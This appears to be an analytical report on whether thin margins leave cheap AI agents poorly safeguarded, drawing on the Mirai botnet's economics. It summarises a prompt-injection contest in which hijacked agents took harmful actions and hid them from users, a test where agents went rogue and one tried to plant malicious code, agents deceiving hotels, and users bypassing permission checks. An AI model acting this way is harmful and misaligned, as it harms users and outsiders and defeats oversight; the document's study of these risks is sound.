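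Low margins directly affect which safeguards a maker chooses. A maker of expensive agents has good reason to replace prompts with an automatic check, while a maker of cheap agents has good reason to keep the prompts and skip the check. The maker of cheap agents also has good reason to add a switch that turns the prompts off, since the switch costs almost nothing and keeps impatient customers. A user who turns the prompts off has neither protection.

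People do use such switches, and not only on cheap products. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often an automatic reviewer that users had little or no control over. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its main plans for its reviewer and began paying for it itself. The company says the reviewer uses only "a small number of extra tokens" per action, but a maker with a $3 margin would still have to pay for them.

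### What economists have measured

Most economic work on this question is still theoretical. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) applies Akerlof's argument to agents hired for work. Buyers who can't judge an agent's quality will pay less for any agent, so good ones may spread more slowly. The paper also predicts moral hazard, meaning hidden behaviour that benefits the seller at the buyer's expense. For example, a seller who charges by the length of an agent's answers has an incentive to pad them. The complaints from OpenClaw users show that such padding could go unnoticed, but not that anyone padded anything on purpose.

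*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys a wider range of possible market failures, mostly as open questions for other economists. One is that if many firms use the same agent, its mistakes will be correlated and won't average out across the economy. Camera brands that bought the same firmware had a similar problem.

Some experimental evidence on buyers comes from *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), which built a small market for lemons with 330 participants. Over 30 rounds, each participant judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, either alone or by handing the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

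Participants who received no information about quality used AI too little when most of the systems were good and too much when most were bad, and they learned only slightly from experience. Other participants saw an accuracy score, although a third of the bad systems also scored high. The scores still improved people's choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. With full information, participants avoided the bad systems but handed over only about 58% of their decisions, although the good systems would nearly always have done better.

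So hidden quality distorts people's use of AI, and incomplete information can help. But the experiment fixed the systems' prices and quality in advance, so it couldn't show whether sellers would respond by spending less on quality. Participants also learned after every round whether the answer was right. Buyers of agents get no such feedback about resistance to attacks, because on most days there is no attack. This makes security harder to learn about than accuracy.

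### Why agents might still do better than cameras

The most obvious reason for optimism is that people want an agent that obeys them. Buyers didn't choose cameras for their resistance to botnets, but an agent that misunderstands its user or follows a stranger's instructions does its job badly. Some spending on alignment therefore improves the product, and competition should encourage it.

But obeying the user doesn't protect anyone else. The agent that invents a bereavement to get a hotel discount is doing what some users would like. Hadfield and Koh describe a similar danger in bargaining, where each person would benefit from sending a tougher negotiator, but everyone may end up with worse deals. Their argument is theoretical, but it suggests a problem that cameras didn't have. If buyers prefer an agent that takes advantage of other people, protecting those people will reduce the maker's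 sales as well as use computing. In the formula, *λ* for that kind of harm could be negative.

The small number of model providers also helps. Nearly all the prominent agents in the 2025 index ran on models from three companies, so an improvement by one provider can reach many products at once, including those whose makers have never thought about safety. Model providers are also well known, unlike the factories behind the camera brands, so when an agent misbehaves, headlines may well name both the provider and the maker.

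This advantage weakens as makers move to open-weight models, which anyone can alter. The Economist's *AI agents lie, cheat and steal* (August 2026) describes growing competition from cheaper Chinese open-weight models and notes that Meta had just released an open-weight version of its most powerful model. The makers with the thinnest margins have the most to gain from such models. Most of them probably won't remove the alignment, since leaving it in costs them nothing. The larger risk from ordinary commercial makers is that they run the model without the filters its developer would supply on its own service.

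Central control is perhaps the biggest advantage AI agents have over cameras. Anthropic announced on August 7, 2026 that automatic review would become the default for most Claude Code subscribers, and the change began a week later. Camera makers could not make such a change on devices that had no way to receive updates. A provider can also cut off an agent maker or block a dangerous kind of request for everyone at once. Central control can spread a mistake just as quickly, but someone can then correct it.

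Agents that run on users' own machines are largely beyond this control. A provider can still refuse to serve the model behind such an agent, unless the user has downloaded the model too, but it can't patch the agent's own software. People have a reason to host agents themselves because it is cheaper. Voss (2026), in *Managed OpenClaw Costs $55/Month, Self-Hosting Costs $6*, compares KiloClaw, a service that ran OpenClaw for its customers at $55 a month, with renting a basic server for $6 to $10. Model fees were extra in both cases. KiloClaw made users approve every shell command, a direct instruction to the computer, and they couldn't turn this off. Calder (2026), in *Is KiloClaw Worth $55/Month After Anaconda's Acquisition?*, reports that the service closed to new users after another company bought its parent. The takeover seems to explain the closure better than the price or the strict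 approvals do. Anyone who moved to a private server became responsible for installing security fixes.

Reputation gives providers another reason to take care. The Economist reports that rogue and unreliable agents are deterring businesses and that investors are putting large sums into firms that promise to control them. The valuation of one such firm, Cyera, quadrupled to $12 billion in 18 months. An executive at GoDaddy, which also sells in this market, said customers need only "get snake-bitten once and you'd never go back". These firms profit from the fear they describe, but their sales suggest that some buyers will pay for protection.

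Those buyers are mostly businesses protecting themselves, and they have staff who can compare products. A person paying $20 a month is more likely to compare prices and how much the agent gets done without help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers mostly measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. Anthropic likewise advertises that business customers who adopted automatic review submitted about 25% more finished code changes, although this may be because keen users adopted it first. A rival can match that selling point by letting its agent run unattended, without paying for any review of what it does.

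## Are cheaper agents less well safeguarded?

An agent's price has so far been a poor guide to its protections. In hijacking tests, the company that trained the model has mattered more than the model's size, and one provider's smallest model has resisted hijacking better than another's flagship. Cheap AI toys have failed badly, but one of the worst ran on a leading company's model and behaved much better a year later.

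### What agent makers disclose

The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026 by Staufer and colleagues, records what the makers of 30 agents told the public about them. The 30 were chosen from 95 candidates found by AI research tools. Each had to work with little supervision, pursue a goal through several steps, act outside the conversation and handle loosely worded requests. Each also had to be a public, general-purpose product that people could use without programming skills. The agent or its maker had to be prominent as well. A company worth $1 billion qualified, as did an open-source project with 20,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub.

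Twelve of the 30 agents were chat products, five were browser agents, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Seven researchers used public documents, websites and demonstrations to fill in 45 fields for each agent. Each researcher covered certain fields across all the agents, which kept the standard consistent, and a colleague checked every entry. The makers had four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four of them sent substantive comments.

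Eight of the fields dealt with safety: guardrails, isolation from other systems, risk evaluations, safety evaluations, outside testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields. They could fill all eight for Anthropic's Claude Code, but only one each for Manus and Moonshot AI's agent.

According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 13 of the agents had "frontier levels" of autonomy. Only four of those disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to its model. In the whole index, only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own safety reports. All four come from companies that train their own models.

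These figures measure disclosure, not safety. The researchers didn't test any of the agents, and an empty entry means they found no information. A maker could test its product thoroughly and publish nothing, while a well-publicised flaw fills the field for known incidents. Claude Code, the best-documented agent, was also one of eight with known incidents or reported security concerns.

The index contains even less evidence about price. Its entry rules favour prominent products, so an obscure maker's $5 agent wouldn't appear. Among the agents included, the business platforms lacked 66% of the safety information, the browser agents 60% and the chat products 44%, even though several of the chat products have free versions. This is the opposite of the order we would expect if low prices made companies secretive. The business platforms may have said little for a different reason, since companies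 such as Salesforce and Zapier offer optional guardrails for customers to set up, and business platforms mostly describe safety as data security and compliance certificates.

### Hijacking tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested agents running on models from DeepSeek, the low-priced Chinese provider. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of these models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on leading American models.

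The 12-fold gap seems to support the hypothesis, but CAISI also found that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it needs more tokens for a task. A maker who chose DeepSeek to save money could therefore have ended up paying more for an agent that was easier to hijack. The gap is also between providers, so we can't separate the effect of low prices from the effect of different training.

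The security company Gray Swan AI ran a public contest that allows finer comparisons. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent emails, and let the contestant write one piece of the material the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and then gave the user no hint of it. The organisers disguised the models' names so that contestants couldn't deliberately favour one company.

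| Model | Type | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's largest in the contest | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's middle model | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic's smallest | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI's open-weight model | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's flagship | 8.5% |

Among Anthropic's models, the smaller ones were easier to hijack. Attacks on Haiku succeeded 2.6 times as often as attacks on Opus. Haiku's failures were also harder to notice, because its reply concealed the attack in about 42% of the cases where it took the harmful action, compared with 24% for Opus. Haiku's true disadvantage may be larger, because the organisers let it reason before acting but not Opus or Sonnet, and Kimi K2 was somewhat harder to hijack when it could reason.

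The differences between providers were bigger. Attacks on Haiku succeeded less than a sixth as often as attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a maker who picked Haiku to save money would have had a safer agent than a rival using Google's flagship. The age of a model also mattered. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better than Nova 1 Premier, even though Lite is the more modest product. After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models and on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. These attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

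Dziemian and colleagues also compared each model's hijacking rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Models with higher scores tended to have slightly lower hijacking rates (a correlation of −0.31), but with 13 models, a correlation this weak could easily be chance. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74, a strong link, to about +0.29, a weak link in the opposite direction. The contest results therefore don't rule out that more capable models are much harder to hijack. But models of similar ability can differ widely, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had very different hijacking rates even though both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond.

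Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which is seldom true of real attackers. The rates are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often attacks will succeed in practice. All the contest models date from 2025, and the companies have since released newer ones. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper and Google employees did not, but the models' names were disguised, so it is hard to see how this could have biased the results.

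Open-weight models, the obvious choice for makers with thin margins, were generally weaker in the contest, but they vary a lot. The security company F5 scores models on how well they resist prompt injection and attempts to extract forbidden answers. In July 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 led the ranking with 93, while the Chinese open-weight models Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 81 and 47. F5 benefits when customers worry about security, but its scores suggest that a maker could choose a fairly resistant open-weight model.

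### AI toys

The contest ran every model in the organisers' own test environment, so it couldn't show which safeguards agent makers add or leave out. Tests of AI toys come closer to showing this because the testers bought finished products. Most AI toys mainly talk, so they aren't agents in the strict sense. But a toy maker, like a small agent maker, often rents a model, writes some software around it and competes with dozens of similar products. Toy makers' margins are probably thin, because the price also has to cover the hardware and the retailer's share, although the test results give only prices.

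The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, included AI toys in its annual survey for the first time in 2025. Murray, Cross and colleagues reported in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (2025) that such toys could have disturbing conversations with children. The worst was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy. According to The National (2025), it had very few guardrails, gave detailed instructions for lighting a match, and discussed sexually explicit topics in conversations lasting more than ten minutes.

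Kumma ran on a model from OpenAI, which said it had blocked FoloToy from its products, according to Futurism. FoloToy temporarily suspended sales, carried out a safety audit and changed the toy. The changes seem to have worked. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in PIRG's next round of tests, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

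Other makers did worse in 2026. PIRG tested seven toys. Two of them, a $120 panda from GoLabs and a plastic bunny from Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items at home. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations continued. The bunny had also failed the year before, and Alilo had then promised a "rigorous and detailed review". Alilo markets the toy for children as young as three and charges $4.99 a month for the chatbot.

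Common Sense Media (2026), which rates media for families, tested AI toys and found that all of them had guardrails around sensitive topics, but 27% of their outputs were still inappropriate for children. A survey like the AI Agent Index would have recorded guardrails for all of these toys.

Both organisations campaign for children's safety, and their testers were looking for failures, so the results show what can go wrong more than how often it does. Campaigners found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, priced from $29 to $499, and PIRG tested only seven toys, too few to show whether the cheapest are worse than the most expensive. The bear and the panda do at least show that a more expensive toy isn't always better safeguarded.

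OpenAI's action against FoloToy did not close the market to similar products. In March 2026, PIRG tried signing up as a developer with five model providers. Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions and required only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers intended to do with its models. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, PIRG also found more than 20 toys running on ChatGPT. Its researchers built their own teddy-bear chatbots in 15 minutes. A provider's power to cut off a maker is useful after a scandal, but it prevents little if the provider doesn't know what its customers are building.

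Shops reacted more broadly. Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys PIRG flagged. After more than 150 organisations and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay, Amazon went further and removed toys from eight brands, according to a list from the campaign group Fairplay in Giella (2026), *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*. Amazon said brands must now get its approval before selling AI toys and meet extra safety and privacy requirements.

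One of the eight was Miko. PIRG had found that Miko's robot had improved, and Miko says PIRG's report credited it with the most consistent guardrails. Akerlof's argument about hidden quality applies here too, because a maker gains little from being careful if shops judge it by the average maker of AI toys. Amazon's approval process could change that, but only if it distinguishes good toys from bad ones. Fairplay complained that Amazon hadn't explained how the process would work.

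California's four-year ban on certain AI companion toys for children under 16 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and New York's five-year ban on certain chatbot toys for children 12 and under takes effect on February 22, 2027.

### Separating the causes

A cheap agent may be poorly protected because its model is small, the provider trained the model badly, or the agent's maker left out safeguards or chose careless default settings. The maker can change the model's size or training only by switching models, but it is largely responsible for the safeguards and defaults.

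Anthropic's three models provide the best evidence on the effect of size, because one company trained them all at around the same time. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against the smallest and cheapest model, compared with 0.5% against the largest. That difference matters, but it is modest compared with the differences between providers, and it comes from a single family of models.

Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training probably affect its resistance to hijacking more than its general ability does. They note that an earlier public contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also suggested this. Poor training isn't necessarily the result of a tight budget. Google could easily have afforded to make Gemini 2.5 Pro harder to hijack, and Gemini 3 Pro was much more resistant.

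The toys show what can happen when a maker adds too few safeguards to a rented model. OpenAI's model was meant for adults, and telling an adult how to light a match is harmless. FoloToy knew that Kumma would be talking to children, which the model might not detect, so Kumma needed a safeguard designed for them. The alignment work that comes with a rented model may not fit the maker's customers, and the maker has to add more safeguards when those customers are more unusual.

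FoloToy's improvement also suggests that the company could afford the protections, since it provided them after a scandal stopped its sales. In the earlier formula, the scandal suddenly raised *λ*, the maker's share of the harm. The company may have added a new filter, changed the model's instructions or switched to a different model, and testing the finished toy can't show which it did.

It is even harder to blame careless defaults on thin margins, because better defaults cost so little. Many Amazon listings promoted AI toys for children as young as three while showing age settings of 16 to 18. PIRG found that Ropet's robotic pet took photographs even in "Minor Mode", which was supposed to prevent that. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four agents in the index in the middle of a task: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. The four include open-source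 software and a product from one of the world's largest technology companies.

### Failures of expensive agents

Claude Opus 4.5, the best-defended model in the contest, fell to at least one attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. The attacks that beat it also worked best against the other models, succeeding 44% to 81% of the time on each. None of the attacks taken from the open-weight Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attacker who defeats an expensive model can therefore reuse the attack on cheaper ones, but attacks developed on cheaper models usually don't work on expensive ones. Even if every agent has weaknesses, owners of cheap agents may face more attackers who can exploit them.

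Safety involves more than resistance to hijacking, and expensive models may be more dangerous than cheap ones when it comes to misalignment. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that Britain's AI Security Institute ran 122 times on several models. The institute counted 19 cases of an agent going rogue, 17 involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, a top-end model, and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most notable case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project.

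These counts aren't rates, since the institute may not have run each model equally often. They also don't show that a cheap model would have behaved better. A weaker model might have tried the same thing and failed, or never have got far enough to try. A maker that buys the most capable model gets better resistance to attack, but also an agent that can do more damage when it goes wrong on its own, so the agent needs tighter limits on what it can access.

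### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would test agents as customers buy them. Researchers would sample products at many prices from app stores and online marketplaces, including obscure ones, and attack each one while it runs on its default settings. They would then repeat the attacks with the strictest settings the maker offers. If an agent became much safer, its defaults were part of the problem.

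Next, they would run the agents on the same model. Any remaining differences would come from the makers' own software and safeguards. This is possible for open-source agents and for products that let users pick a model, as nine of the 30 in the index explicitly do. Running one agent on several models would show the effect of the model provider's training. Running it on a small and a large model from the same provider would come close to isolating the effect of model size.

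Testers would have to tailor their attacks to each agent, as NIST advises, because an agent can resist last year's attacks and still have weaknesses of its own. Skilled attackers would also have to put the same effort into each agent. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between hijacking rates of 1% and 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 attempts on every agent. More attempts would not make up for testing too few agents. If the true correlation between price and hijacking were as weak as the one between ability and hijacking in the contest, researchers would need about 80 agents for the same chance of detecting it.

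Some tasks should involve no attacker. For example, the agent might be able to finish a booking more cheaply by deceiving the hotel. The researchers would record harm to users separately from harm to outsiders, because the economic argument implies that makers will protect their customers first.

Even a clear link between price and safety wouldn't prove that thin margins caused it, because makers of cheap agents may also be smaller, newer or less skilled. A sudden change in costs would provide better evidence. DeepSeek's price rise in August 2026 raised costs for makers that used V4-Flash but not for those using other providers' models. Researchers who had tested both groups beforehand could have tested them again a few months later, to see whether the makers facing higher costs had dropped checks, added options to turn off prompts or moved to a less resistant model. Because each maker would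 be compared with its own earlier record, lasting differences in size and skill wouldn't distort the result. The next large price change will allow the same comparison if someone has tested the agents beforehand.

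## What harm did insecure devices do, and who paid for it?

The best-documented case of harm from cheap devices is Mirai, the botnet that disrupted the internet address provider Dyn in October 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs its first seven months. Mirai's operators needed little skill, because they could take over hundreds of thousands of machines by guessing factory passwords.

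### How Mirai recruited devices

A camera infected with Mirai sent short probes to random internet addresses to find machines that accepted logins through Telnet, an old system for controlling a computer with typed commands. When a machine answered, the camera tried ten pairs of usernames and passwords, picked at random from a list of 62. If a pair worked, the camera sent the login and the machine's address to the attackers' server. Another program then logged in, checked the machine's processor type and installed the matching version of Mirai. The newly infected machine began sending its own probes while it waited for a command to attack.

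Restarting a device removed Mirai, but a device that still had its factory password was soon infected again. KrebsOnSecurity (2018), journalist Brian Krebs's news site, estimated that a typical cheap camera lasted about three minutes online before Mirai took it over.

The first probes came from a single address at a hosting company on August 1, 2016. The botnet had 11,000 devices ten minutes after it emerged and nearly 65,000 after 20 hours. For most of September it had 200,000 to 300,000. It peaked at about 600,000 only at the end of November, after attackers began exploiting a flaw in the remote-management software of home routers, so better passwords alone would not have prevented the peak. Deutsche Telekom soon patched its customers' routers, and by late February 2017 about 100,000 infected devices remained.

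The researchers could track this growth because of a quirk in Mirai's code. They monitored a "network telescope", a block of 4.7 million internet addresses with no ordinary machines behind them, so any traffic that arrived there was suspicious. A message that opens an internet connection carries a number that is normally random, but in Mirai's probes it always matched the destination address. The researchers found 116 billion such matches among the 370 billion messages that reached the telescope, whereas chance alone would have produced about 86.

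Those probes came from 55 million addresses, about 90 times the botnet's peak size. Internet providers often give a device a new address, so counting addresses greatly exaggerates the number of devices. The researchers instead counted how many machines were probing at the start of each hour.

Researchers used a regular survey of how devices on the internet identify themselves to find out what the infected machines were. They could identify the device behind fewer than a third of the responses, and most of those devices were cameras, video recorders and routers. The makers with the most infected devices included Dahua, Huawei, ZTE and Cisco, so well-known brands were at fault as well as obscure ones.

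### The attacks of 2016

On September 21, Mirai hit Krebs's site with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the average of the 269 attacks on the site since 2012. The site was offline for nearly four days. The hosting company OVH was attacked in the same week. The attack on October 21 was on Dyn, which translated names such as twitter.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its failure cut people off from Twitter, Amazon, Netflix and PayPal, even though those companies' own machines were working.

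Antonakakis and colleagues think the main target was a gaming network rather than Dyn. The attackers' commands listed the Dyn servers that handled PlayStation's addresses, and the same botnet was attacking other gaming services that day. If they are right, Netflix's customers lost service because of an attack meant for someone else.

The researchers learned of these orders from the security company Akamai, which connected a fake infected device to the attackers' servers and recorded the commands it received. After removing repeats, the researchers counted 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets in five months. The targets included Minecraft servers, a Russian cooking blog, an Italian politician's website and two sites run by Chinese dissidents. The most frequent target was Lonestar Cell, a telephone company in Liberia. Observers disagree about whether the attacks on it affected the country's internet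 as a whole.

The infected devices and their targets were mostly in different countries, so the devices' owners usually had no connection with the people harmed. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices on the day of the attack on Krebs, while about half of all targets were in the United States.

### From Mirai to Kimwolf

On September 30, 2016, Mirai's source code appeared on a hacker forum, where anyone could copy it. Antonakakis and colleagues later found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests that many people were running their own versions. Between November and February, they collected 48 new lists of usernames and passwords. The botnet that attacked Dyn three weeks after the release was already a different one from the original. Rival operators also attacked one another, and about a tenth of the control servers were targets.

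Arresting Mirai's creators therefore could not end the attacks. In August 2026, ten years after the first probes, the website-protection company Cloudflare (2026) blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it classified as Mirai's. That was about a fifth of the network-layer attack traffic it blocked from July to September. Network-layer attacks clog a connection with data, rather than overwhelming a website with page requests.

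The largest recent botnets are Aisuru, which appeared in late 2024, and its offshoot Kimwolf, which started from it in October 2025, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Mirai had looked for devices reachable directly from the internet, so a camera behind a well-configured router had been fairly safe. Kimwolf could also infect devices behind a home router. KrebsOnSecurity reported in January 2026 that it had grown to more than two million devices, largely by infecting unofficial Android TV boxes. The security firm Synthient disclosed the flaw on January 2, which slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets soon copied its method.

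The attacks grew much faster than the number of devices. The biggest one on record reached 31.4 terabits per second (Tbps), 50 times the 2016 attack on Krebs, and lasted 35 seconds. TechRadar's *The biggest DDoS attack ever has been detected* dates it to December 19, 2025, the start of a long Aisuru-Kimwolf campaign, but Paganini (2026), in *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*, puts it a month earlier. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* supports the earlier date, placing the record "just weeks" before the campaign, whose own attacks reached no more than 24 Tbps. Cloudflare's two later reports, covering January to September 2026, announce no larger attack.

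On March 19, 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. Investigators seized domains and servers that the operators had used to control more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man from Ottawa on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf.

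### Did the police action work?

Cloudflare counted far fewer very large attacks in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and suggested that the March action was "possibly" the reason. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026) makes that explanation less convincing, because the growth it reports came after the March action.

| Quarter | Attacks above 1 Tbps |
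|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 219 |
| January–March 2026 | 130 |
| April–June 2026 | 805 |
| July–September 2026 | 251 |

The number of attacks rose sixfold just after the police action and didn't fall until the summer. Even then, it stayed higher than before the action. The action may have prevented an even larger rise, or it may have left millions of vulnerable devices for new operators to take over. The timing of the fall better fits two later events, the Ottawa arrest and Operation PowerOFF, in which 21 countries moved against services that sell DDoS attacks. In its report on the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026) suggested that PowerOFF might explain a decline in attack traffic after April. Quarterly totals can't separate these effects.

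Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter, about three times as many as a year earlier. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) gives a smaller increase, apparently because it compares with the previous quarter. Almost all of the attacks were small and brief. About 98% stayed below one gigabit per second and 96% ended within ten minutes, though Cloudflare warns that a tenth of a gigabit per second can overwhelm an ordinary website.

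Insecure consumer devices can't be blamed for all 18.2 million attacks. In late 2025, most of the DDoS attacks Cloudflare saw came from addresses belonging to cloud companies such as DigitalOcean and Microsoft. In the first half of 2026, attackers also made more use of reflection, which doesn't require hijacked cameras. They send requests to badly configured servers under the victim's address, and the servers flood the victim with replies. The record-size attacks are better evidence of the harm insecure devices did, since the best-known ones came from botnets made up mostly of such devices.

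Other companies report quite different figures. NETSCOUT counted 9.1 million attacks in the first half of 2026 (Gibson, *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks*, 2026), while Cloudflare counted 23.2 million at the network layer alone. The security company Link11 saw attacks on European organisations fall by 42% in the same period (Woollacott, *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, 2026). Each company sees mainly its own customers' traffic and decides for itself when a burst of traffic counts as a new attack. They all also sell DDoS protection, so they have an interest in alarming figures. The trend within one company's data is more informative than any of the totals, unless its customers or definitions change.

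### Who paid

The 2016 attack on Krebs's site is a good place to follow the money, because estimates exist for nearly everyone involved.

| Who | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|
| Person who bought the attack | A few hundred dollars |
| Owners of the hijacked devices | About $324,000, or $13.50 each |
| A company defending the site | Millions of dollars, by Akamai's estimate |
| Makers of the devices | No published estimate |

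The low price comes from one of Mirai's convicted creators, who told KrebsOnSecurity that the buyer could use about 24,000 devices, a small part of the botnet. At that price, each device cost a cent or two.

Akamai had been protecting Krebs's site for free, and dropped it when the flood began to affect paying customers. Its figure of millions is an estimate of what continuing would have cost, and nobody paid it. Google then took over the site's protection, also for free, and absorbed the cost. The harm to Krebs was therefore the days his site was offline.

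The estimate for owners comes from rIoT, a study by four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. According to The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins* (2018), they bought several devices but managed to infect only a Samsung camera and a Dreambox video recorder with Mirai. The infection raised the recorder's electricity use by less than 1% and the camera's by about 13%. Most of the $13.50 was the estimated price of the extra internet traffic, which owners with unlimited connections don't pay for separately.

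Krebs thought the figure was too high, and the researchers agreed that the cost might never appear on an owner's bill. They argued that internet providers have to carry the traffic and will eventually pass the expense on to their customers. If so, customers who never bought a camera bear part of the owners' cost. For the Dyn attack, the earlier estimate of $115,000 for all owners works out at about $1 for each of the 107,000 attacking addresses in Dyn's data.

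These estimates leave out harm inside the home. A report by OXIL on insecure devices describes threats to owners' safety and privacy, and cites a researcher who showed in 2015 that he could take remote control of two insulin pumps. Nobody has estimated the cost of a stranger watching a family through its own camera. If such intrusions are common, owners have lost much more than the $13.50 suggests.

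The targets lost more, but their losses are not much better documented. The U.S. Department of Justice says that some victims of the four botnets lost tens of thousands of dollars each, and that criminals demanded payment from some of them to stop the attacks. In an industry survey that KrebsOnSecurity cites, 56% of organisations had lost between $10,000 and $100,000 to DDoS attacks in 2017. Krebs adds that many victims never come forward, which makes it hard for prosecutors to show the $50,000 to $100,000 in losses that federal cases often require.

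The available figures don't support any estimate of the total loss from these attacks. According to the Justice Department, the four botnets issued more than 316,000 attack commands between them, but operators often send the same command several times. In the Mirai data, 64,000 commands turned out to be about 15,000 attacks, and at that ratio the four botnets launched about 75,000. Many of those probably lasted seconds or failed against a protected target. Multiplying the number of commands by a typical loss of $10,000 gives a total of over $3 billion, which is therefore not credible.

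Insecure devices harmed some people who neither owned them nor were targets of the attacks. Most of the traffic in Aisuru's October 2025 attacks came from devices on American networks such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon, and KrebsOnSecurity reports that this concentration made it harder to limit the collateral damage. NETSCOUT also found that attack traffic leaving a network had disrupted operations when the volume was large enough. An attack on someone else can therefore disrupt an internet provider whose customers' television boxes are taking part.

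The cost of defence is also widely shared. Cloudflare has 500 Tbps of network capacity, about 16 times the record attack, and gives all its customers DDoS protection without charging for the amount of traffic. Its paying customers presumably cover the cost. Cloudflare also uses this network to deliver web pages quickly, so not all of its cost is due to insecure devices. But website owners who want their sites to survive a large attack now have little choice but to rely on a company of that size. Cloudflare says an attack of 100 gigabits per second, less than a sixth the size of the one Krebs faced in 2016, is enough to knock most unprotected data centres offline.

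### What hijacked devices earn

Criminals can also earn money from a botnet without launching attacks. In October 2025, KrebsOnSecurity reported that Aisuru's operators had begun renting out hundreds of thousands of infected devices as residential proxies, which pass a customer's internet traffic through someone's home connection so that it appears to come from an ordinary household. Criminals use these proxies to hide. The report also linked the glut of them to large-scale data collection for AI projects, since households are harder for websites to block than data centres.

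KrebsOnSecurity called renting out infected devices as proxies more lucrative and sustainable than DDoS attacks, although public estimates of the income are lacking. It is also less likely to be noticed. The victim of an attack complains and sometimes calls the police. A proxy operator earns more the longer a device stays infected, and so has good reason to keep the television box working well and use too little bandwidth for the family to notice the internet slowing down. The harm falls on websites that can't tell customers from scrapers, and perhaps on a household whose address turns up in a fraud investigation.

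The two businesses can also overlap. NETSCOUT found that some residential proxies had been used in DDoS attacks, which made the attack traffic harder to distinguish from real customers' traffic.

### How little reached the makers

The Justice Department's account of the March 2026 action describes seized servers and investigations of the people who ran the botnets, but mentions no penalty for any company that made or sold the infected devices. Some makers may still have spent money on patches or recalls, or lost customers after bad publicity. Published estimates cover the losses of targets and owners, not makers, so the maker's share *λ* has to be inferred.

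If defending Krebs's site would have cost $3 million, then adding the Berkeley estimate for owners brings the total harm to about $3.3 million, of which owners bore about a tenth. At the rates assumed earlier for cameras, the makers would have borne about 5%. But owners who never notice an infection don't ask for refunds, so their true share was probably lower. At 2%, the makers of the 24,000 devices would together have borne about $66,000, or less than $3 per device.

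On these assumptions, each device cost its owner at most $13.50 and everyone else a combined $125. Neither sum would justify a lawsuit against a camera company, or even much of a repair. The total damage is large because an attacker can direct all 24,000 devices at one website, while the owners' costs stay spread over 24,000 households.

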